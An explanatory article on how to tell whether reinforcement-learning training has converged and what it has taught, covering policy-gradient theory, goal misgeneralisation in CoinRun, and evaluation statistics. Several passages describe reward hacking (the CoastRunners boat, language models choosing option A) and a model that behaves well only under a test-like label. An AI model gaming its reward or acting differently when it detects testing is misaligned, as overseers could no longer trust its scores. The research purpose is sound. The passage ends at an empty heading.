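# Making the convergence of reinforcement learning interpretable: how to tell whether training has settled and what it has taught

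## Reinforcement learning and what can converge in it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards its actions earn. Engineers have used it to train programs that play board games and video games, to control robots, and more recently to train the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. A training run consists of thousands or millions of small adjustments, and somebody has to decide when it has finished. Several things in a run can settle, not necessarily at the same time. People usually call a run converged when the reward stops rising, but the reward curve tracks only one of these things.

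### The training loop

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent interacts with an environment. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward, $r$. For a chess program, the state is the board position, the action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems, these probabilities are computed by a neural network, whose adjustable weights are the parameters $\theta$. One game or task from start to finish is an episode, and the record of it is a rollout.

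The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. Both the policy and the environment can involve chance, so training aims to maximise the expected return $J(\theta)$, the average over all the episodes the policy might produce. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) expresses this goal as minimising regret, the best achievable expected return minus the policy's own. A policy with zero regret is optimal, but outside small test problems nobody knows the best achievable return.

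The algorithms rely mainly on two further quantities. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in that state and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

Policy-gradient methods move $\theta$ in the direction that raises expected return. Leaving out the discount weights, that direction is, as Murphy derives in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024),

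$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the change in parameters that makes the action more likely, and the advantage sets the size and sign of the step. Actions that did better than average become more probable, and the others become less probable. Using raw returns instead of advantages would give the same direction on average, because the effect of subtracting a number that depends only on the state averages to zero across the policy's actions, but individual updates would be much noisier. Each round of training runs the policy, records rollouts, estimates advantages and takes a small step, and the next round starts with the updated policy.

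### Q-learning, PPO and GRPO

Q-learning has no separate policy to train. It stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, and after each transition to a new state $s'$ it shifts the estimate a little:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate (the greedy action) and sometimes a random one, to keep exploring. The target of the update contains $Q$ itself, so one estimate depends on another. This is called bootstrapping. Murphy illustrates it with a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 past the far end, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$. After the first episode, the value of moving forward is 1 in the last square. It becomes 0.9 in the middle square after the second episode and 0.81 in the first square after the third, so the reward affects the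 estimates one square further back with each episode. The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned Atari games from screen images, replaces the table with a neural network.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. It collects rollouts with the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, estimates advantages with the help of a second network that predicts values (the critic), and then makes several passes over the same batch. For each action it computes the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta(a|s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)$ and maximises the average of

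$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective for an action with a positive advantage stops growing once the action is 1.2 times as probable as it was, so raising its probability further gains nothing on this batch. For an action with a negative advantage, the objective stops growing once the probability falls to 0.8 times what it was.

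Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the critic, and dropping it saves roughly half the memory and time for a large language model. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often about eight, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the correct answers get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

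For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the reward normally arrives once, at the end of the answer. The source of the reward varies between projects. In training on human preferences, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model $R$ so that the probability of a rater preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(R(y_w) - R(y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. RL then raises the language model's score under $R$, usually with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In training on checkable answers, a program awards 1 or 0 depending on whether the final number matches or the code passes its unit tests. A flat return therefore means a steady score from a fitted approximation of what raters like when training uses human preferences, but a steady rate of correct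 final answers when it uses checkable ones, with no information about how the model reached them. Both kinds of training leave room for reward hacking, which means scoring highly by a route the designers did not intend.

### Why RL is harder to read than supervised learning

In supervised learning, the model fits a fixed dataset of inputs and labels. If its error on held-out examples from that dataset goes down, it has improved at the task. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, contrasts this with RL, where the states the agent visits and the values it is trying to predict both change as its policy improves. RL training looks like ordinary gradient descent but lacks its convergence guarantees in many settings of interest.

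Convergence is hard to judge in reinforcement learning because the policy produces its own data. Elliott and colleagues state formally that every trajectory in an RL data set comes from a distribution that depends on the parameters of the policy that generated it. An agent that learns to avoid a difficult room stops collecting data about it, and its prediction error may fall for that reason alone. The error may also rise as the agent gets better, because the agent reaches new regions of a game where the critic doesn't yet have good estimates. The expected return can only be estimated by averaging over recent rollouts, which are a different sample from a different policy each time.

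Loss curves, the standard way to monitor supervised learning, are much less informative in reinforcement learning. In GRPO, for example, the advantages within a group sum to zero, so the objective starts at zero on every fresh batch, whether the model solves a tenth of its problems or nine tenths.

Neural networks complicate convergence because all states share the same weights. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how each update on a small batch also changes the outputs for states outside the batch. These unintended changes in the value estimates alter the policy, which then affects the value estimates again.

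### Return, value estimates, policy and parameters

Four things can converge in a training run: the objective (the expected return or the regret), the value estimates (the predictions of the critic or the Q-function), the policy (the action probabilities in every state), and the parameters (the weights). Each has converged when it no longer changes.

In a fixed environment, frozen policy parameters imply a frozen policy, and a frozen policy implies a steady expected return. Neither implication holds in reverse. Many policy networks end in a softmax, which turns one raw score per action (a logit) into probabilities. Adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities, so the parameters can change without changing the policy. In one common case, the policy converges because the parameters do not. If one action is best, its softmax probability approaches 1 only as its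 logit grows without limit relative to the others. Value estimates can settle on wrong numbers, and a critic can keep improving for some time after the policy has stopped changing.

That a steady return does not imply a steady policy takes only one state and two actions to show. Let actions A and B each pay 1 on average, and let $p$ be the probability of A. The expected return is

$$J = p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 1 = 1$$

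for every $p$. Both advantages are zero. The exact gradient in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) is proportional to an action's probability times its advantage, so it is zero too, and a policy trained on exact gradients would stay wherever it started.

Actual training works from samples. Write $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and let the rewards have random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. With the correct baseline of 1, drawing A changes $\theta$ by $\eta(r-1)(1-p)$ and drawing B changes it by $-\eta(r-1)p$. These changes average to zero, but each has a typical size of $\eta\,\sigma_r\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so $\theta$ follows a random walk. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\sigma_r = 1$ and a start at $p = 0.5$, four hundred updates typically move $p$ to around 0.7 or 0.3. The expected return stays the same, and nothing pulls $p$ back unless the designers add a term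 that does so, such as a bonus for spread-out probabilities. The steps also shrink near 0 and 1, so $p$ tends to stay there once it arrives, which looks like a firm preference. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can therefore end up favoring different actions with the same expected return.

*Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) derives the same result for any number of actions under a related update. The action probabilities follow a drift-diffusion process, and when all rewards are equal, the reward-driven part of the drift vanishes and only terms set by the noise remain. Reducing the noise does not always help, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales even tiny random differences in reward up to advantages of ordinary size.

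Exact ties are rare, but near ties behave similarly. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) studies a problem with two almost equally good actions and several clearly worse ones. Unless the learning rate is very small, policy gradient effectively chooses between the top two at random while it is still eliminating the rest. By the time the rest are eliminated, one of the top two has a probability close to 1, and it may be the slightly worse one.

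In full-sized systems, the policy can keep changing rapidly after the return curve has flattened and training looks finished. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the greedy action changes in DQN-type agents on Atari games. A single gradient update changed it in roughly 10% of states. More than fifty practitioners, asked informally how many updates a change of that size would take, gave a median answer of 1,000. Late in training, when performance had stopped changing, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. Most of the switches were not between equivalent actions, so ties do not explain the churn. Freezing the data distribution or replacing the bootstrapped targets with actual returns made little difference, but replacing the deep network with a linear function greatly reduced the churn. A greedy policy does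 exaggerate the effect, because a tiny shift in two close estimates can flip the action.

### What the theorems guarantee

The cleanest result concerns Q-learning with a table, one entry per state and action. Its estimates converge to the true optimal values $Q^*$ if every state-action pair comes up infinitely often and the step sizes shrink suitably. The usual condition is $\sum_t \eta_t = \infty$ and $\sum_t \eta_t^2 < \infty$: the steps must add up to enough to escape any starting point, yet die away fast enough to average out the noise. The reason it works is a contraction. One full round of exact updates brings the largest error in the table down by at least the factor $\gamma$,

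$$\max_s |V_{k+1}(s) - V^*(s)| \le \gamma \max_s |V_k(s) - V^*(s)|,$$

and Q-learning approximates such rounds from samples. It does not matter which policy gathered the data, so long as the data cover everything.

Policy gradient has a weaker general guarantee. With suitable step sizes and a smooth objective, the method approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Murphy describes the outcome as a local optimum for many common policy classes. A stationary point can also lie on a plateau, as in the two-action example, where every value of $p$ is a stationary point.

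The tabular softmax policy, which has a separate logit for each state and action, is an exception. With this policy, the method reaches the global optimum if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state and the gradients are exact. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* adds a rate to the earlier asymptotic result, showing that the shortfall in value shrinks like $1/t$ after $t$ updates. A survey, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), gives $(1-\gamma)^3/8$ as the upper limit on the admissible constant learning rate, which is about one eight-millionth for $\gamma = 0.99$.

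The constant hidden in that $1/t$ can be enormous. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs problems in which the method needs exponentially many updates even with exact gradients, a benign starting policy and starting states that make exploration easy. The update for an action is proportional to its current probability, so once the best action has become very improbable, the updates barely raise its probability. On such a problem the return would stay far below the optimum for an impractically long time, even though the convergence theorem holds. A flat stretch of the return curve is therefore weak evidence that training has converged.

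Sampling can remove the guarantee. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) analyses a variant that rescales every gradient to unit length. With positive rewards, each draw of an action raises that action's logit by at least a fixed amount and raises no other logit, so the same action becomes more likely to be drawn next. The probability of drawing that action forever is then greater than zero, and the policy can converge to it even if it is not the best action.

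### The deadly triad

Value-based methods lose their convergence guarantees when they combine function approximation (a formula or network in place of a table), bootstrapping, and off-policy learning (using data from a different policy than the one being evaluated). *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) takes the name "deadly triad" for this combination from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook.

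A two-state case is enough to see the mechanism. Let a single weight $w$ give the first state the value $w$ and the second the value $2w$. The first state leads to the second, the second ends the episode, and all rewards are zero, so the right answer is $w = 0$. An update on the first transition moves $w$ towards the target $\gamma \cdot 2w$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta(2\gamma w - w) = w\,\big(1 + \eta(2\gamma - 1)\big)$$

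With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.1$, each of these updates multiplies $w$ by 1.098, and a hundred of them multiply it by more than ten thousand. The growth depends on each ingredient. If the values were stored in a table, raising the first would not change the second. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return, which is zero. With on-policy data, the second transition would occur as often as the first, and its update multiplies $w$ by 0.6, which more than cancels the growth.

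The classic example of divergence is Baird's counterexample, which has seven states, eight weights and no rewards. Murphy reports that the weights grow without bound, even though setting them all to zero would represent the true values exactly. Learning from on-policy data with a linear approximation, by contrast, has been proved to converge. The proof does not cover all on-policy learning, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points to an example that diverges.

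DQN contains all three ingredients and nevertheless learned to play Atari. It computes its targets from an older, frozen copy of the network, so they don't change with every update. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) notes that deep RL methods of this kind seem to show soft divergence, in which value estimates become unrealistically large without growing forever. Murphy describes a 2024 proof that value learning with a nonlinear network converges even off-policy if the final layer's weights are bounded, the preceding layer is wide enough, and a normalisation step bounds the inputs to that preceding layer. The proof does not show that the resulting policy is any good.

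GRPO avoids most of the deadly triad because it has no value network to bootstrap from and trains on fresh or nearly fresh data. It still has the weaker guarantees of policy gradient methods, and it differs from the method in the theorems because it uses clipping, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and makes repeated passes over each batch.

### Why practice relies on curves

Large runs meet almost none of the conditions in these results. No agent visits every state of a video game infinitely often, let alone every possible conversation. The policy is a deep network, the gradients are noisy, the learning rates are far above the theoretical limits, and training stops when the budget runs out. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) lists as a standard pitfall of the field the assumption that tabular convergence carries over to neural networks. Lyle observes that some of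 the most popular deep RL algorithms need careful tuning and engineering tricks to keep their parameters from diverging.

Practitioners also cannot check the conclusions directly, because calculating regret requires knowing the optimal return, and confirming that a policy has stopped changing would require comparing its successive versions in every state. They can instead plot the average return of recent rollouts against training steps, ideally for several seeds, alongside diagnostics of the policy and the critic.

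## Why a settled return does not say what was learned

Even when the average return has been high and flat for a long time and all seeds give similar results, the return measures only outcomes, and only in the situations that came up in training. Two policies that collect the same rewards in those situations have the same return, however differently they would act elsewhere. Averaging over more rollouts does not distinguish them, because the rollouts don't include the situations where they differ.

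### A corridor with a coin at the end

An agent starts in cell 6 of a corridor of 11 cells and can step left or right. Reaching a coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and in training the coin is always in cell 11. The policy "go right" always steps right, while the policy "go to the coin" steps towards the coin wherever it is. Both are optimal in training, where they take the same five steps from cell 6 to cell 11. They therefore have the same regret and the same return of $\gamma^4$, about 0.96 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

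If the coin now appears at random in one of the ten cells other than the starting cell, "go right" reaches it 50% of the time, when it lies in cells 7 to 11, while "go to the coin" always reaches it.

Other policies fit the training episodes equally well, such as "go to cell 11" or "take five steps right and stop". Moving the coin does not distinguish "go right" from "go to cell 11", since both succeed half the time. To distinguish them, somebody would have to lengthen the corridor and see whether the agent stops at cell 11.

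*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises this situation by defining a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use a one-way condition, calling a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for a proxy goal (here, reaching cell 11) is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such levels never penalises a policy that pursues the proxy optimally.

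A few distinguishing episodes may not be enough. If the coin is randomly placed in a fraction $\alpha$ of training episodes, "go right" succeeds in $1 - \alpha/2$ of all training episodes. With $\alpha = 2\%$, that is 99%, or one missed coin per hundred episodes, which is easy to mistake for noise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, and distinguishing levels make up no more than $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution, then at least one policy that training could accept still pursues the proxy at the expense of the true goal.

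### Which of the equal policies comes out

When several policies earn the same return, something other than the return must determine which one training produces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied this in supervised learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They retrained models for images, medicine and language while changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models scored about the same on held-out data from the training distribution but differed on tests outside it.

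The starting point matters as well. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a policy that mixes several fixed component policies, with trainable softmax weights $w_i$. Let $J$ be the mixture's expected reward and $r^*$ the reward of the best components. For two components that both earn $r^*$, exact gradient ascent gives

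$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (r^* - J)(w_i - w_j).$$

As long as worse components keep $J$ below $r^*$, the more likely of the two components gains probability relative to the other, because each success reinforces the component that produced it and the more likely component produces more successes. So if an untrained network goes right by chance more often than it tracks the coin, training widens the gap even though both behaviors earn the same return. This drift disappears when there are two equally good actions and nothing worse, as in the previous section's example, because then $J = r^*$.

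### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure generalisation. The game has a practically endless supply of generated levels. In each one, the character starts at the far left and must get past fatal obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only reward. The levels vary a great deal, but the coin is always at the far right.

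Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent acts competently in new situations but pursues an unintended goal, even though the training reward was correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is still capable of the intended task and its behaviour fits some other goal. They contrast this with an agent that stops functioning when its view is flipped upside down and gets stuck near the edge of the map.

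An agent that always runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent of the same kind and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that moved right, up-right or down-right at random got it in 55.50%. The agent's success therefore comes mostly from the geometry of the levels, as with the 50% in the corridor, and not from a partly learned goal. Avoiding monsters and lava could explain the remaining 3.63 percentage points.

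Shah and colleagues tested the same point by making the coin invisible. They trained agents from ten seeds with a different algorithm and ran each for 1,000 episodes. The agents earned almost the same reward whether or not they could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues, though, found that their agents missed the coin a little less often than an agent that could not see it would, so their agents may have had a weak tendency to move towards it.

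Varying the coin's position in training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues saw a great improvement when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to learn to find them anywhere. The amount of variation needed differs between games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three maze environments and found that agents given ordinary training misgeneralised until the levels that distinguished the two goals made up about 10% of training in two of the environments and about 1% in the third.

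They also tried a remedy that doesn't require guessing the proxy. An adversary picks the training levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and if the agent ignores the true goal, those are the distinguishing levels. This method was more robust than ordinary training in most cases. It failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the adversary to find, and in the most complex maze one version did worse than ordinary training because its regret estimates were biased.

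Two hypotheses explain the moved-coin results equally well. The agent may have learned to go right, or it may have learned to go to the end wall. To decide between them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic's value estimates, however, were much higher at the end of the level across 950 images, with no discernible effect of the coin, and in the permeable-wall episodes they peaked just before the wall. Attribution maps, which show the pixels that most affect the critic's output, also highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin. Inferring the policy's goal from its critic would therefore have led to the wrong prediction that the agent would stop at the wall.

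It is not always clear which generalisation is wrong. In a maze experiment by the same group, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not distinguish between pursuing the colour and pursuing the shape.

### The same failure in language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a language-model version of CoinRun. They turned school maths problems into four-option questions and used GRPO to train models on a set in which the correct option was always A. Rewards were given only for correct answers. On a test with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and scored about 26%, close to chance, while copies trained on shuffled options scored about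 67%. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and scored 31%. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy under the same reward, so the ambiguous data did not always lead models to learn the shortcut of choosing A.

The models could still do some of the maths. In about 19% of its answers, Qwen2.5-3B worked out the correct number and then selected the wrong option, usually A. The share was 66% under a more lenient check that used another language model as judge.

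### The boat race and reward hacking

The reward was right in CoinRun, but OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case where it was wrong. In the game CoastRunners, the player is meant to finish a boat race, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing ability. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each loop to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

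This is reward hacking, which also occurs in frontier language models. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it as good performance on a proxy reward $\hat r$ and poor performance on the true reward $r^*$. It also cites a stricter notion, under which the two rewards are "hackable" if there are two policies where one scores strictly higher than the other on $\hat r$ but strictly lower on $r^*$. Circling the lagoon and finishing the race are two such policies.

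The simplest way to tell reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation is to score the unwanted behaviour with the reward function used in training. The boat's circling scores very high, which indicates reward hacking. The CoinRun agent scores nothing for running past the coin, so its failure is goal misgeneralisation. The two need different remedies. Training the boat on more varied courses would not help as long as hitting targets earns more reward than finishing. The CoinRun reward function already scores behaviour correctly when the coin is moved, so training only needs to include levels with the coin in different places.

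Real cases can be hard to classify, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can occur in the same system. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. The transcript alone is not enough to tell why. If training contained few harmful requests, the model may have generalised "be informative" too far. But the developers had told their raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so the raters may have preferred such answers, in which case the reward was at fault.

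### What an account of learning has to supply

A useful account of a training run answers five questions, and each answer should be falsifiable. The table lists the questions, with answers for a corridor agent that learned "go right".

| Question | Answer for the corridor agent | Test |
|---|---|---|
| What does the policy do? | It steps right in every cell. | Predict its actions in episodes that played no part in writing the description. |
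| Which cues drive it? | The coin's position has no effect. | Move or hide the coin and keep everything else the same. |
| When did the behaviour appear? | Between the third and fourth checkpoints, say. | Run the same moved-coin test on every checkpoint. |
| Which reward pressure produced it? | The reward for reaching a coin that was always in cell 11. | Retrain with the coin moved in some episodes and see whether the behaviour still appears. |
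| What will it do in new situations? | In a longer corridor, it will walk past cell 11. | Write the forecast down, then run the case. |

A description of behaviour should predict more than a trivial rule would, and it should be shorter than the list of cases it covers. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, managed this for 108 maze agents. Each agent had learned to reach a particular coloured shape, or two in succession, and the researchers then put it in mazes with pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all. They gave each object a single score per agent, fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and predicted which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. Nothing in the reward had required consistent preferences between objects, so the result also shows that behaviour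 outside training can be orderly enough to describe. (They went on to predict the preferences from the agents' training histories.)

Changing a cue is a better test of whether an agent relies on it than looking at what the agent's network responds to. In Pong, the computer opponent follows the ball, so the height of its paddle gives away the height of the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered a flaw in Pong agents by building agents whose intermediate concepts people can read. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, explain that the agents were using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Importance maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made it look as though the agents were tracking everything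 relevant. Performance drops when the opponent is hidden or moves differently.

A good intervention also rules out the obvious alternative explanation. Mishra and colleagues gave their models a question with one harmful and one honest option. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was listed as A, which on its own would look like a corrupted value. When they swapped the two options, the figure fell to 0%. The swap shows that position was driving the model's choice, though only on this single prompt.

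Knowing when an agent learned a behaviour can change how we interpret a peak in its return. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees that grow back more slowly when fewer remain. Reward rose as the agent got better at chopping, then collapsed because it had cut down almost all the trees. It learned to leave some standing only after a long period of near-zero reward. At the first peak, its behaviour fitted "chop as fast as possible" as well as the intended goal of chopping sustainably, because until then it had chopped too poorly for the difference to matter.

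Questions about reward pressure need a comparison run in which the reward or the data differ. In the multiple-choice experiment, the two training sets contained the same questions, options and correct answers and differed only in where the correct answer was placed, so the difference in the models' preference for A can be attributed to the placement. Without such a comparison, an argument that a reward "must have" encouraged some behaviour is much weaker evidence.

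### Having the record and understanding it

A developer may keep every checkpoint, rollout and reward from a run and still be unable to answer these questions. In the corridor example, the coin is in cell 11 in every training episode, so even a million episodes support "go right" and "go to the coin" equally. The saved weights are more useful because the developer can test the trained agent in a corridor that never occurred in training, but the archive doesn't show which corridor to build.

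Even when the training record contains the distinguishing information, a reader can misjudge what an agent has learned. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid world where apples gave a reward of 1, touching a monster gave −1, and shields gave no reward but destroyed monsters. Episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of them. When run for 200 steps, the agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Someone reading the reward log would have seen that apples were rewarded and shields were not, and would have wrongly expected the agents to favor apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved as intended.

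Written reasoning has the same limitation as the rest of the record. A reader who checked only the reasoning in the Qwen2.5-3B answers described above would have concluded that the model had solved many problems on which it then chose the wrong option.

### When testing is enough

Many engineers would say that they can use a system without any of this if it passes broad tests on cases it has not seen, just as people use many drugs and materials they only partly understand. For many purposes they are right. As D'Amour and colleagues put it, a held-out test supports a claim about average performance on future data from the same distribution. That claim can be quite strong. If 3,000 independent test episodes contain no failure, the true failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, whatever the network is doing internally. Where every corridor has its coin in cell 11, "go right" is a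 good policy and there is little reason to replace it.

Even CoinRun provides some evidence for this view. Researchers found the failure by testing and fixed it by varying the training levels, without first working out how the network represented coins or walls. Working out how a network represents things is worth the effort when such testing is likely to miss something.

The argument for testing holds only if the score measures what people care about, the conditions of use resemble the tests, and failures are mild enough to be summarized by an average. If the score is wrong, more testing with the same score repeats the mistake. The boat would have passed any number of held-out races scored by targets. If failures are severe, a rate of one in a thousand may be unacceptable, and the test set may not include the rare cases that matter.

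Changed conditions are the most common difficulty. Blüml and colleagues tested Atari agents on altered, mostly easier versions of games they had mastered, such as a road-crossing game in which the cars had stopped. The scores of IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep RL agents they tried, still fell by more than half in 10 of 15 games. Human volunteers, after briefly practising the originals, did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15. The agents' high scores on the original games were a poor guide to how they would perform on the altered ones.

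Testers can widen the range of conditions, but only in ways they think of. Shah and colleagues point out that any training set holds countless features fixed without anyone noticing. Their example is a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when few testers would have thought to include one. The assistant might learn to book restaurants instead of arranging meetings where its user wants them.

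Passing tests is even weaker evidence if the system can tell tests from real use. Barzdukas and colleagues built an artificial case by fine-tuning a small language model to act as one of two characters, Alice, who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, or Bob, who does the reverse. The questions were the same under both labels. Reinforcement learning on label A alone selected Alice, which raised accuracy under label A from 0.40 to 0.63 and cut it under label B from 0.40 to zero. Any number of new questions labelled A would have shown only the improvement. Changing the label on a single batch exposes the failure, but a tester has to suspect that the label matters before trying it.

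## Testing whether the return has settled

Ordinary statistics can largely answer whether the return has settled, which is a narrower question than what the policy has learned. The developer saves checkpoints throughout the run, evaluates each on the same episodes, and repeats the run with several seeds. They then test whether the evaluation return still has a slope over a window chosen in advance, and train for longer to see whether the plateau holds.

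### Training return and evaluation return

The curve on a training dashboard usually shows the training return, an average over the episodes that the policy generated while it was learning. This average mixes several successive policies and often includes exploratory random actions. The evaluation return comes from running a frozen checkpoint in separate episodes that are not used for training. A claim that training has finished is about a fixed policy, so it needs the evaluation return as evidence. The two returns can move in opposite directions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on RL for language models, mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

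Every checkpoint should be evaluated on the same starting states, levels or prompts, because otherwise an easy batch can look like progress. The rule for selecting actions also has to stay the same. A policy can act greedily, taking its most probable action, or sample from its probabilities. Suppose it gives the right action a probability of 0.9 at each of ten steps, and one mistake ends the episode. Greedy selection then succeeds every time, while sampling succeeds about 35% of the time. The evaluation should use whichever rule the finished system will use. For a language model, the rule includes the sampling temperature and the length limit.

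The number of episodes determines how small a change the evaluation can detect. If the true success rate is 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 100 episodes and 2 points with 1,000. Popular maths benchmarks have far fewer questions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine unchanged models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between repetitions. The variation was largest on two competition sets with 30 and 40 questions, where one more correct answer raises a checkpoint's score by about 3 points.

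### A rocket that lands 96.656% of the time

In *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty*, Chowdhury and Joshi (2026) used PPO to train a controller for a simulated rocket in wind and turbulence. Training had three stages: flying to a hover point, descending softly near the pad, and doing both in one flight. In the third stage, the rolling average of the return stayed around 9 to 10 for much of the run. They judged the finished policy by running it for 100,000 separate episodes rather than by that curve. It landed successfully in 96,656 episodes, touched down outside the permitted limits in 3,237 and ran out of time in 107.

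The curve could not have supplied this figure because the average return changes little with the success rate. Under the reward formula, a typical successful landing adds about 4.7 to the return and a near miss subtracts about 1.5, so a fall in the success rate from 97% to 90% would lower the average return by less than half a point. That drop would not be visible in a curve that already varies between 9 and 10. The evaluation also showed that the policy succeeded in 98.84% of calm episodes but in only 88.07% of those in the most severe fifth of the weather range.

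The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate, a confidence interval for proportions that never goes below 0% or above 100%, runs from 96.543% to 96.766%. It is narrow because there were many episodes, but they all tested one trained policy. As Chowdhury and Joshi point out, the interval does not cover the variation between training runs, so a policy trained with a second seed might land 97% of the time or 60%. The definition of success also ignores tilt, and one landing counted as a success had the rocket leaning at 50.71 degrees when it touched down.

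In the second stage, the rolling return recovered to around zero and then turned negative, while episodes became longer again. Chowdhury and Joshi declined to call this convergence and recommended evaluating the checkpoints.

### What processing does to a curve

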